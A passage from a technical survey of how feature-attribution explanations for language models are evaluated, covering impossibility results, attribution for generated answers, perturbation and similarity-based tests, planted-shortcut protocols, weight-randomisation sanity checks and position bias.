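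Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting complete and linear scores is guaranteed to predict the model's behaviour near the input better than random guessing. This affects anyone who uses such scores to decide whether a model relies on a spurious feature, or to advise a person on what to change. For example, if a loan applicant's income receives a large positive share of the risk, the model assigned the applicant more risk than the reference profile, but a small rise in income might still increase that risk.

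The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. It is a worst-case guarantee about a whole class of models and does not show that integrated gradients gives misleading scores for any particular model. Some summaries overstate the result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but their own comparison lists integrated gradients and exact Shapley values as both complete and linear, so those two properties are compatible.

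Some inferences remain possible despite the theorem. In a linear model with weights w, the score of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), so anyone who knows xⱼ and x′ⱼ can recover wⱼ if the two values differ. Gradients can answer questions about very small changes, because the theorem doesn't apply to them (they are not complete) and they give the model's exact slope at the input. They distinguish g from h, for example, because the slopes are 1 and −1. But a method the theorem doesn't apply to can still be unreliable, and a gradient can be zero for a feature that accounts for the whole output.

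Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard the theorem as a consequence of very general assumptions and think the problem lies in the axioms. They show that any complete and linear method that gives unused features zero must be close to input×gradient when the model is nearly linear. The difference is zero for a linear model, and their bound on it grows with the model's curvature and the number of input coordinates. A language model is far from linear and has thousands of embedding coordinates for each token, so the bound is unlikely to be informative for it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau still require attribution methods to be linear, but no longer require them to be complete.

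For text, the theorem applies more directly to embeddings than to words, because words cannot be changed by small amounts. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* reports experiments on tabular data and images. Word scores have a similar limitation, however. In a one-word review, completeness requires the score of "superb" to equal the model's output for that word minus its output for the reference, such as a mask token. The score measures the effect of masking "superb", but it does not depend on the output for "decent", so a user cannot use it to predict what would happen if the reviewer had written "decent" instead.

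Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, a researcher who wants to know which single deletion would change the label of a 100-token review can try all 100. Testing every pair takes 4,950 runs, which is still feasible for many models. Testing every set of ten would take about 17 trillion runs, so an attribution becomes useful for choosing which sets to try.

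## Evaluating attributions for generated text

With a sentiment classifier, an evaluator only has to decide which label to explain. A generated answer offers more choices. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = 1, …, T

An evaluator can explain one term of this sum, the whole sum, or the change in the answer's wording when the prompt changes. This choice can change which prompt tokens rank highest.

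### Generated tokens are both output and input

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists five things a researcher has to specify: the score to attribute, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates the text, and the features that may receive attribution. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive attribution, "Le chien est" may receive most of the attribution for "noir", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive attribution, "black" should receive the most. The French words then stay in the input, but the attribution method holds them fixed and gives them no attribution.

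An attribution for generated text can explain the choice of the next token given everything so far, or it can identify which part of a source document led to a statement. Both can be correct, but people may mistake one for the other. Suppose a model's summary contains a false statement, and an attribution of the first kind gives most of the weight to the summary's own preceding words. A developer who wants to know which part of the document led to the error might conclude that the document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy.

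An answer's own earlier tokens can receive a large share of the attribution. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the language model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions, with answers of up to 16 tokens. The answer's earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the chat template's formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings with and without this change had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, just over half of their top five tokens. These figures come from one attribution method and short answers, and the share for generated tokens could be quite different in an answer of several hundred tokens.

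### Logit, log-probability or probability

Even for a single token, an attribution can depend on whether it explains the token's logit or its probability. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, with logits of 3 for "Oslo" and 2 for "Bergen", so "Oslo" has a probability of 0.73. If removing a prompt word leaves the first logit at 3 but raises the second to 4, the probability of "Oslo" falls to 0.27. An attribution of the logit of "Oslo" gives that word a score of zero, although the word made "Oslo" more likely by lowering the logit of "Bergen".

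In Nguyen's experiment, rankings of prompt tokens based on the logit had a correlation of 0.57 with those based on the log-probability and 0.62 with those based on the probability. The log-probability and probability rankings agreed least, with a correlation of 0.47. This last result is specific to integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path. The gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, and because the probability changes along the path, the two measures weight the points on it differently. At any one input, the two gradients rank tokens identically. Leave-one-out also ranks them identically, since the logarithm preserves order.

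Integrated gradients also failed to satisfy completeness on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the embeddings move along the path, the router can switch sub-networks, which makes the output jump in a way that the gradients do not capture. With 50 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 121% of that change. Keeping the router's original choices reduced the gap to 37%, and to 17% with 200 steps. The rankings were still useful, beating random orders for 91% of answer tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with these results. A large gap is more serious for measures such as infidelity, which use the values of the scores and not just their order.

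### Tests on a single next token

Researchers can avoid the problem of long answers by explaining one token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, LTP, that starts from the vector the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carries it backwards through a linearized version of the network. The paper tests LTP with two measures, disruption and recovery, which are similar to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Disruption is the probability of the correct next token after setting the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero, so lower is better. Recovery is the same probability after setting all the other embeddings to zero, so higher is better. The table shows the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve for Llama-3.1-8B. Known 1000 consists of factual sentences to complete, and SQuAD consists of questions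 about a passage.

| Attribution method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP leads on all three datasets, but its advantage over mean attention on SQuAD is small. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that it does so well on reviews because it can gather evidence from many words. Random scores provide a check on the test itself. They should average zero if the curves run evenly from no tokens to all of them, because tokens kept at random are as informative as those left over. Their 8.6 on Known 1000 must come from noise or an uneven choice of steps. If it is noise, LTP's 8.5-point lead on that dataset is not very reliable.

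Another problem is that LTP attributes the logit, while disruption and recovery use the probability, so LTP misses words that act by suppressing rival answers. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this and leave probabilities for future work. The test also uses the correct next token, so on a question that the model gets wrong, the attribution would explain an answer that the model didn't give.

### Evaluating a fixed answer step by step

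For a longer answer, the researcher can generate it once and then measure how probable that exact text remains when parts of the prompt are missing. Take a prompt that reads "Ada was born in Leeds. She studied chemistry. In 2010 she moved to Oslo. Where does Ada live?" The evaluation has five steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and keep its answer, "She lives in Oslo".
2. Attribute each of the four answer tokens to the prompt tokens. This produces a table of scores with a row for each answer token and a column for each prompt token.
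3. Combine the rows into one score per prompt token, and combine those into one score per word or sentence.
4. Remove the highest-scoring sentence, here "In 2010 she moved to Oslo".
5. Feed the shortened prompt and the original answer to the model, and record the log-probability of each answer token without letting the model write anything new.

With invented figures, the last step might give:

| Answer token | Log-probability, full prompt | Log-probability, sentence removed | Drop |
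|---|---|---|---|
| She | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| lives | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| in | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oslo | −0.1 | −4.9 | 4.8 |
| Total | −0.9 | −6.0 | 5.1 |

Nearly all of the drop comes from "Oslo". *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the total drop by the number of answer tokens, which gives an average of about 1.3 here. If the model had added eight polite words that the removal did not affect, the total would still be 5.1 but the average would be 0.4. Dividing by length does not change which rationale does best for a single answer, but when scores are combined across many answers, it gives short answers more weight relative to long ones. A researcher interested in the fact rather than the phrasing can score "Oslo" alone.

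Nguyen's rule for perturbation tests is to perturb only the features that may receive attribution, keep everything else fixed, and re-score the original answer using the same score that the attribution explains. Generating a new answer would measure what the model would have said after the perturbation, not how strongly the prompt supported the original answer.

### From tokens to sentences

The way the third step combines token scores can change the ranking, as it can for words split into several tokens. Suppose that a prompt has one sentence of 20 tokens that score 0.02 each, and another of 4 tokens that score 0.05 each. Adding the scores ranks the long sentence first (0.40 against 0.20), while averaging them ranks the short one first (0.05 against 0.02). Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*,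 add token scores when they compare sentence rankings. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average the scores over every pair of a token in the input sentence and a token in the output sentence.

Summing the token scores in each sentence keeps their total equal to the total change in output, but favours long sentences. Averaging removes the advantage of length but can hide one decisive word, such as "not", among many that do not matter. With either rule, positive and negative scores cancel out, so a sentence with strong evidence on both sides can end up near zero. Perturbation methods can avoid the problem by removing whole sentences instead of tokens and scoring the effect, as Walker and Ewetz do. This also takes fewer model runs than removing tokens one at a time.

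### A fixed answer still leaves some noise

When a model samples its tokens, the same prompt can produce many answers, so the evaluator has to choose one to hold fixed. Shilpika and colleagues ran each prompt 500 times and kept the most frequent response. Re-scoring a fixed response involves no sampling, but they note that graphics processors can return slightly different log-probabilities for identical text because the order of arithmetic operations varies. Small drops in log-probability therefore mean little unless the evaluator has re-scored the unchanged prompt several times or made the calculations deterministic.

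One study compared its log-ratio score with five other methods on six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. The score was the best or close to the best in most cases on infidelity, normalized AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But the study used only seven prompts, and its deletion test replaced tokens instead of dropping them, which is close to how the score itself works.

Shilpika and colleagues also replaced each prompt token with the model's most probable alternatives and had the model generate a new response. The model produced its original response less often when the replaced token had a score far from zero, so scores computed for a fixed answer indicated which tokens could change what the model writes.

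The two kinds of test can still disagree. Llama-3.2-1B gave a garbled response to a prompt that began with the label "Passage". Part of that label had a negative score, meaning that the response would on average have been more probable with something else in its place. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", which the model seemed to favour given that response, it wrote a more coherent response instead of repeating the garbled one. This can happen because a change that makes one response more probable can raise the probability of a competing response even more.

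### Influence that passes through earlier steps

Fixing the answer causes a problem when a model reasons in several steps. Suppose the prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. He gives away 5 pens", and the model generates "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". For the second step, the model can take the 12 from its own first step. Attributing the second step to the prompt alone may then give credit only to the sentence about giving pens away.

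Walker and Ewetz propose CAGE, which follows influence through the intermediate steps. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. If A(t, j) is the direct influence of sentence j on generated sentence t, the total influence of a prompt sentence is

total(j → t) = A(t, j) + Σᵢ A(t, i) × total(j → i)

where the sum covers the sentences generated before t. Suppose that "12 − 5 = 7" gets 0.6 of its influence from the first step and 0.4 from the sentence about giving pens away, and that the first step depends equally on the other two prompt sentences. Each of these then receives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the three prompt scores add up to 1.

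To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the deletion curve, where smaller is better. The results for Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, are typical:

| Underlying attribution method | Direct influence only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 |
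| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 | 0.320 |

CAGE improved on direct influence in all 120 such comparisons, across four models and three datasets, with average gains of 11% to 16%. The paper's headline figure of 40% comes instead from measuring whether the attribution covers the sentences needed to solve a maths problem. The choice of underlying method mattered more than adding CAGE's graph, since sentence replacement without CAGE did better than integrated gradients with it. However, sentence replacement and context length probing have an advantage in these comparisons because they insert the same end-of-sequence tokens as the test.

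The interpretation of the gains depends on which part of the output the test scores. If the test keeps "3 × 4 = 12" in place and re-scores only "12 − 5 = 7", deleting the sentence about boxes should have little effect, so the test would miss the indirect influence that CAGE is meant to find. If the test scores both steps, the deletion also lowers the probability of the first step, which an attribution of the second step alone is not meant to predict. Walker and Ewetz describe their measure as "the probability of generating the original output", which could mean the second step alone or both steps.

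CAGE also relies on its simplifying rules. With sentence replacement on the larger Qwen 3 14B, the area was 0.179 without CAGE, 0.139 with it, and 0.183 with CAGE but without its rescaling. Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it cannot identify sentences that made the answer less likely.

### Writing a new answer and comparing the two

Many commercial models return only text, so an outside evaluator cannot re-score a fixed answer. The alternative is to remove part of the prompt, let the model write a new answer, and measure how similar it is to the original. TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for prompt tokens, also relies on similarity between answers.

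The similarity measure then becomes part of the output being explained. The new answer to the question about Ada could be "Her home is in Oslo", which rewords the original without changing its meaning, or "She lives in Bergen", which changes the fact but shares most of the original wording. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts, may rate both answers as close to the original. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text logically implies another, is meant to distinguish them. Sampling also adds variation, since the answer can change even when the prompt does not.

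Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared attributions based on five text-based scores with attributions based on the average log-probability of a fixed answer. Their framework, MExGen, first scores whole sentences and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words, which limits the number of model runs. They used it to explain news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, and answers by Flan-T5-Large to questions about a passage. Attributions based on different text scores mostly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 for summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 for answers. Their correlations with the log-probability attributions were much lower, at 0.43 to 0.58 for summaries and 0.44 to 0.47 for answers. Agreement among text-based scores is therefore weak evidence that their attributions match those based on the log-probability of a fixed answer.

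The choice of score also affects which attributions look faithful. Attributions generally did best when the test used the same score they did. Log-probability attributions held up best when the scores differed, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available. Among the other scores, BERTScore, which compares the two texts' word representations, came closest to log-probability. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought BERTScore attributions explained the model's summaries better, and 35% chose log-probability attributions. The survey measured how convincing the explanations looked, and its result differs from that of the fixed-answer test, where log-probability did better.

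The main baseline for MExGen was PartitionSHAP, which assigns Shapley values to spans of tokens. The test removed up to 20% of the tokens and measured the area under the curve of the change in output, so a higher score is better. All three versions of MExGen scored higher than PartitionSHAP on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest difference was for Llama-3 on SQuAD, where the best version scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. PartitionSHAP scored higher for Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail news articles, with 33.2 against about 32 for MExGen. Leave-one-out, the simplest version of MExGen, never scored far below the other two.

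MExGen's advantage over the models' own explanations depended much more on the score. Granite-3.3-8B ranked the parts of each article by their importance to its summary. On the XSUM news dataset, MExGen's LIME-based version scored 18.9 against 9.5 for this ranking with log-probability, but 15.4 against 12.4 with BARTScore, another text-based score. For DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, MExGen scored 14.1 with BARTScore, against 13.5 for the model's own ranking. MExGen computed its attributions with the same score that the test used, which a model ranking its own input cannot do, so part of the advantage may come from that match.

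### When the similarity measure decides the ranking

Rezaee and colleagues tested the same attributions with three scores. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of facts about a person, asked for a biography based only on those facts, and tried to identify the facts behind a chosen sentence. Their own method, ESCI, trains a small model on many prompts and responses and then selects facts without running the language model again. For each method, they measured how well the target sentence survived when the model received only the selected facts, and how well it survived when those facts were missing. They call the second quantity comprehensiveness, but here a low value is good, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' definition. The table shows the first quantity minus the second, so higher is better:

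| Attribution method | Entailment (new answer) | Cosine similarity (new answer) | Log-likelihood (fixed sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, asked for scores | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-2-9B, asked for scores | 0.083 | −0.015 | −0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
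| Mistral-7B, asked for scores | 0.050 | −0.010 | −0.064 |
| Random scores | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching, which picks the facts that share wording with the target sentence, ranks sixth by entailment, second by cosine similarity and first by log-likelihood. Llama's explanation of its own output looks somewhat faithful by entailment but not by the other two scores. ESCI beats this self-explanation on all three scores, but it beats string matching only on entailment.

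Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard and warn that likelihood tests favour methods that use likelihoods. This bias cannot explain why string matching succeeded, because string matching does not use the model. The task was to restate given facts, so shared wording is good evidence of where a sentence came from.

The entailment score also has a weakness, because it compares only entailment with contradiction and ignores the "neutral" class. Suppose that a new biography does not mention the target fact, and the entailment model gives logits of 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 6 for neutral. Neutral then has a probability of 99%, but the score is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73, as if the biography still largely supported the fact.

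As with soft removal, the amount of text each method keeps matters. Rezaee and colleagues keep every sentence with a positive score, so this amount can vary between methods. The negative results for random scores suggest that random scoring selected fewer facts than it left out.

The results for a second model, Gemma-2-9B, are not a convincing replication. For ESCI, string matching, LIME and Gemini, the entailment scores are exactly 0.180 higher than Llama's with only the selected facts and exactly 0.060 higher without them. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce such constant differences, so there is reason for caution about the Llama figures too.

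### Answers from memory

A model may also be able to produce the answer without the prompt. If the biography is of a famous physicist, removing the birthplace from the list may not change the output, because the model learned it in training. Rezaee and colleagues say this is why the target sentence often remained after the selected facts were removed. The average entailment score after removal was between 0.42 and 0.54 for every method except random scores, although the treatment of neutral verdicts could also have contributed to these scores.

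Memory affects fixed answers too, since the original sentence stays probable. The log-likelihood score partly corrects for this by subtracting the result for an empty prompt. With L for the log-likelihood of the target sentence and x′ for the shortened prompt, it is

retention = [L(x′) − L(empty)] / [L(x) − L(empty)]

limited to values between 0 and 1. If L is −10 with the full prompt, −30 with an empty one and −25 without the selected facts, the retention is 5/20 = 0.25. For the physicist, an empty prompt might already give −12. The denominator is then only 2, and a change of 1 in the log-likelihood moves the score by half its range.

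As with "superb" and "wonderful", there are two sources of evidence, but here one of them is inside the model. If the model would have written the same sentence without the fact, then low comprehensiveness, as DeYoung and colleagues define it, is an accurate result, even if the answer repeats the fact word for word. Re-scoring the answer with all the facts removed shows how much effect there was for any attribution to find. Using invented people largely removes the source inside the model, but the model is then tested on a task where it has to depend on the prompt.

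## Tests in which the important tokens are known in advance

Researchers can test attributions more directly, without removing tokens, by building cases in which they know which tokens a model uses. For example, they can insert a made-up word, "zib", into some of the film reviews in a training set and label all of those reviews negative. If the trained model then classifies every review containing "zib" as negative, a faithful attribution should rank "zib" first. Researchers can also inject words that should get low scores, as in the evaluation of TokenSHAP.

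### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol for developers who want to find shortcuts, meaning rules that predict the label in the training data but would fail elsewhere. They start from a BERT sentiment classifier and a review containing the name "eastwood". One attribution method gave this word the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in between. A developer who suspected the model of relying on names would not know which to believe. The protocol has five steps:

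1. Choose a rule and invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset.
2. Insert these tokens into copies of existing texts, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data, which grows by 20%.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a second model of the same architecture on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be right nearly every time and the second only half the time.
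5. Compute attributions for the first model and measure precision, the share of the k planted tokens that are among the k highest-scoring tokens.

The fourth step shows that the model uses the planted tokens and that nothing else in these texts predicts the label. The models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on every such test set, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate.

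In the simplest rule, a single planted token determines the label. In a second rule, the token determines the label only if another planted token is also present. A third depends on order, so that "zib" before "zob" means negative and the reverse means positive. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the tokens alone into ordinary texts without changing their labels. Real shortcuts can also depend on combinations of tokens. Earlier studies found that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews relied on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" by itself means little.

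The table shows precision on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture. The texts average 20 tokens, so choosing tokens at random would find about 5% of the planted tokens under the one-token rule and about 10% under the two-token rules.

| Attribution method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
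|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of its components | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input×gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method for one architecture can be among the worst for the other. Input×gradient found every planted token in the LSTM but only 29% in BERT. The length of the gradient worked almost perfectly for BERT but found only half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Success on the one-token rule also did not reliably predict success on the others. On the longer IMDb reviews, input×gradient's score for the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule required a second token for context.

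Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, reduced precision from 0.99 to 0.41. For integrated gradients with BERT, the one-token precision was 0.29 with a zero embedding as the reference input, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with the padding token. But the padding token gave only 0.14 on ordered pairs. All these figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little.

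Precision doesn't measure how far down the list a missed token is, so Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, the average number of tokens a user must read from the top to find the whole shortcut. For ordered pairs in a dataset of toxic comments, the two LSTM gradient scores had similar precision (0.56 for the gradient's length and 0.60 for its mean), but their mean ranks were 13 and 21, respectively. Scoring by the gradient's mean often put one planted token near the top and the other much further down.

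Low precision means that a method is bad at finding shortcuts, but it does not prove that the scores are wrong about what they measure. A gradient, for example, measures only the effect of tiny changes. High precision supports using the method to look for the same kind of rule in the same kind of model.

### Randomising the weights

An earlier test relies only on knowing that two attributions should differ, so it needs no planted tokens. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the new attributions with the originals at each stage. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so an attribution that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. In a second version, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network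 until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its attributions with those of a normally trained network.

Gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries gradients backwards, failed, as did the related method Guided GradCAM. Their images barely changed even when all the weights were random, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model.

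The result for integrated gradients and input×gradient depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. A linear model with two inputs can illustrate why. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with x = (1, 0), and replace the trained weights (0.5, 0.2) with the random weights (−0.3, 0.8):

| | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.8 |
| Input×gradient | 0.5, 0 | −0.3, 0 |

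The input×gradient scores stay in the same order when ranked by absolute size, because an input of zero always gets a score of zero, but the order reverses when they are ranked by signed value. In the experiments, too, the outline of a bird remained visible in these methods' images after several blocks of layers had become random. Rankings by absolute size stayed similar, while the correlation between signed rankings fell to zero almost immediately.

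Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that text behaves differently from images in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. After they randomised the weights of a BERT sentiment classifier, the median similarity between the old and new integrated-gradients scores was close to zero, even though the method multiplies by the input. They suggest that this is because positive and negative terms cancel when a token's score is summed over all the dimensions of its embedding, and because embeddings lack the visible structure of an image. They used only ten sentences, but the result is reason enough not to reject integrated gradients for text on the basis of the image results.

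This test is very easy to pass. Even random scores would pass it, because each new set has nothing in common with the last. Failing is more serious, but a failure can depend on the images used. If an image contains only one object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained model and a random one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these tasks.

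Researchers still use the test on image models. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to 565 images. When one network's weights were fully random, switching image regions on and off, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, no longer changed its output. Both methods therefore gave every region the same score. The similarity to the original was set to zero by convention, so a zero in this test can mean that the output did not depend on the regions at all.

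### Position and lexical bias in models trained on random labels

Random labels can also reveal whether an attribution method gives higher scores to certain tokens regardless of what they contribute. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with randomly assigned labels. No position or token predicts the label, so each position should get the top score equally often over many texts. A method has a position bias if it systematically favors some positions, and a lexical bias if it favors some words or punctuation marks.

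They made three datasets, each with 8,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences. One mixes the words "table" and "the" with periods, another mixes periods and commas, and each sequence in the third is a random ordering of different punctuation marks. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times on each dataset. As expected, the models did no better than chance, with F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.55.

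For each of six attribution methods, Kamp and colleagues recorded where the highest-scoring token was in every test sequence. They then compared the distribution P of these positions with the uniform distribution U, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

bias = √[ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ uᵢ log₂(uᵢ/mᵢ) ], where mᵢ = (pᵢ + uᵢ)/2

The distance is 0 if every position comes first equally often. With 20 positions, it reaches 0.92 if the same position always comes first. The table shows the position bias:

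| Attribution method | Words and periods, BERT | Words and periods, ModernBERT | Periods and commas, BERT | Periods and commas, ModernBERT | Punctuation marks, BERT | Punctuation marks, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
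| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns. Its value of 0.66 for ModernBERT is what a method would get if it picked the same position in about 76% of the sequences and spread its other picks evenly. For ModernBERT, the gradient favoured the start of the sequence.

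On the punctuation marks, the same method and model had almost no position bias (0.05) but a lexical bias of 0.56, the largest in the study. BERT had the lower lexical bias in 15 of 18 comparisons, and ModernBERT the lower position bias in 13. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, although two models are little evidence for one. The two kinds of bias are also on different scales. With only periods and commas to choose from, a method that always picked the period would have a lexical bias of 0.56, the maximum for that dataset.

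Some of the bias may come from the models. Random labels ensure that no position is useful, but a model can still respond more to the first token, perhaps because of its pretraining. If it does, a gradient ranking that puts that token first is correct. However, the other methods mostly showed less bias on the same models, so the choice of method clearly contributes.

Kamp and colleagues also tested a task with a real signal. They trained the models to recognise texts about causes and effects, and arranged each set of three sentences in all six orders. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. The attributions for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, while those for ModernBERT were mostly closer to uniform. The biases were much smaller than in the artificial data, for example 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME on ModernBERT's positive texts. The maximum bias is lower with three positions,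 at 0.68 instead of 0.92, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference.

### Whether faithfulness scores should have caught the bias

On the dataset of punctuation marks, Kamp and colleagues also computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with the single highest-scoring token as the rationale. All the sufficiency scores were within 0.07 of zero, and all the comprehensiveness scores were within 0.01 of zero. The plain gradient looked no worse than the other methods, despite its strong biases. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot detect such biases in models that failed to learn their task.

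One can reply that zero is the correct score, because if a model relies on nothing in the text, removing any token should leave its output unchanged, and so should keeping only that token. Kamp and colleagues accept this and suggest using the scores to check whether the model found an accidental pattern to exploit, since values near zero correctly indicate that it did not. A comprehensiveness of zero also shows that the top token did not matter, whichever token it was. But when no token matters, the measures can't be used to determine which of the six methods is best at finding important tokens.

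However, the zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Kamp and colleagues describe the scores as changes in the probability of the true label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues used the predicted label. If removing a token always lowers the probability of class 1 by 0.3, the true label's probability falls by 0.3 in the half of the texts randomly labeled class 1 and rises by 0.3 in the other half. The average is zero even though the model depends heavily on the token. Using the predicted label would show whether these models relied on any of the tokens.

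The bias may also matter less than the distances suggest, because the analysis keeps only the top token. If a model hardly responds to its input, all the scores may be tiny, and a difference of 0.001 could decide which token comes first. A reader might notice this from the scores, but not from a highlighted word alone.

### Known answers in prompts

With large language models, researchers can put the decisive evidence in the prompt instead of the training data. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that contradict what they had learned. One passage put the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so an attribution method should rank the passage high. If it answers "Newport", it probably relied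 on memory. In some prompts a second passage named another city, so the answer showed which passage the model had followed.

The study covered five language models, four datasets and four attribution methods. The best was MechLight, which Sun and colleagues built for this purpose from the attention heads that matter most when a model uses its context. Integrated gradients and ordinary attention scores did poorly in most settings. Every method became less accurate as the passages got longer.

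All four methods also had a position bias when there were two passages. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, which was nearer the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Sun and colleagues swapped the order of the passages to separate this bias from the effect of their content. A user trying to find out which of two retrieved documents led to an answer could therefore get a different result if the documents were in a different order.

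This design identifies the right passage more reliably than the right word. The framework also specifies that "Ankara" should be the top token, but the model needs the name of the club to connect the city with the question, so an attribution that ranks "Newport County" first is not obviously wrong.

### When the model does not need the planted cue

A planted cue is the right answer for an attribution method only if the model uses it. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows how this condition can fail. The researchers gave six language models a list of worked examples followed by a question. All but one of the examples fit two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. The remaining example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", fits only the first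 rule, so it should get the highest attribution score.

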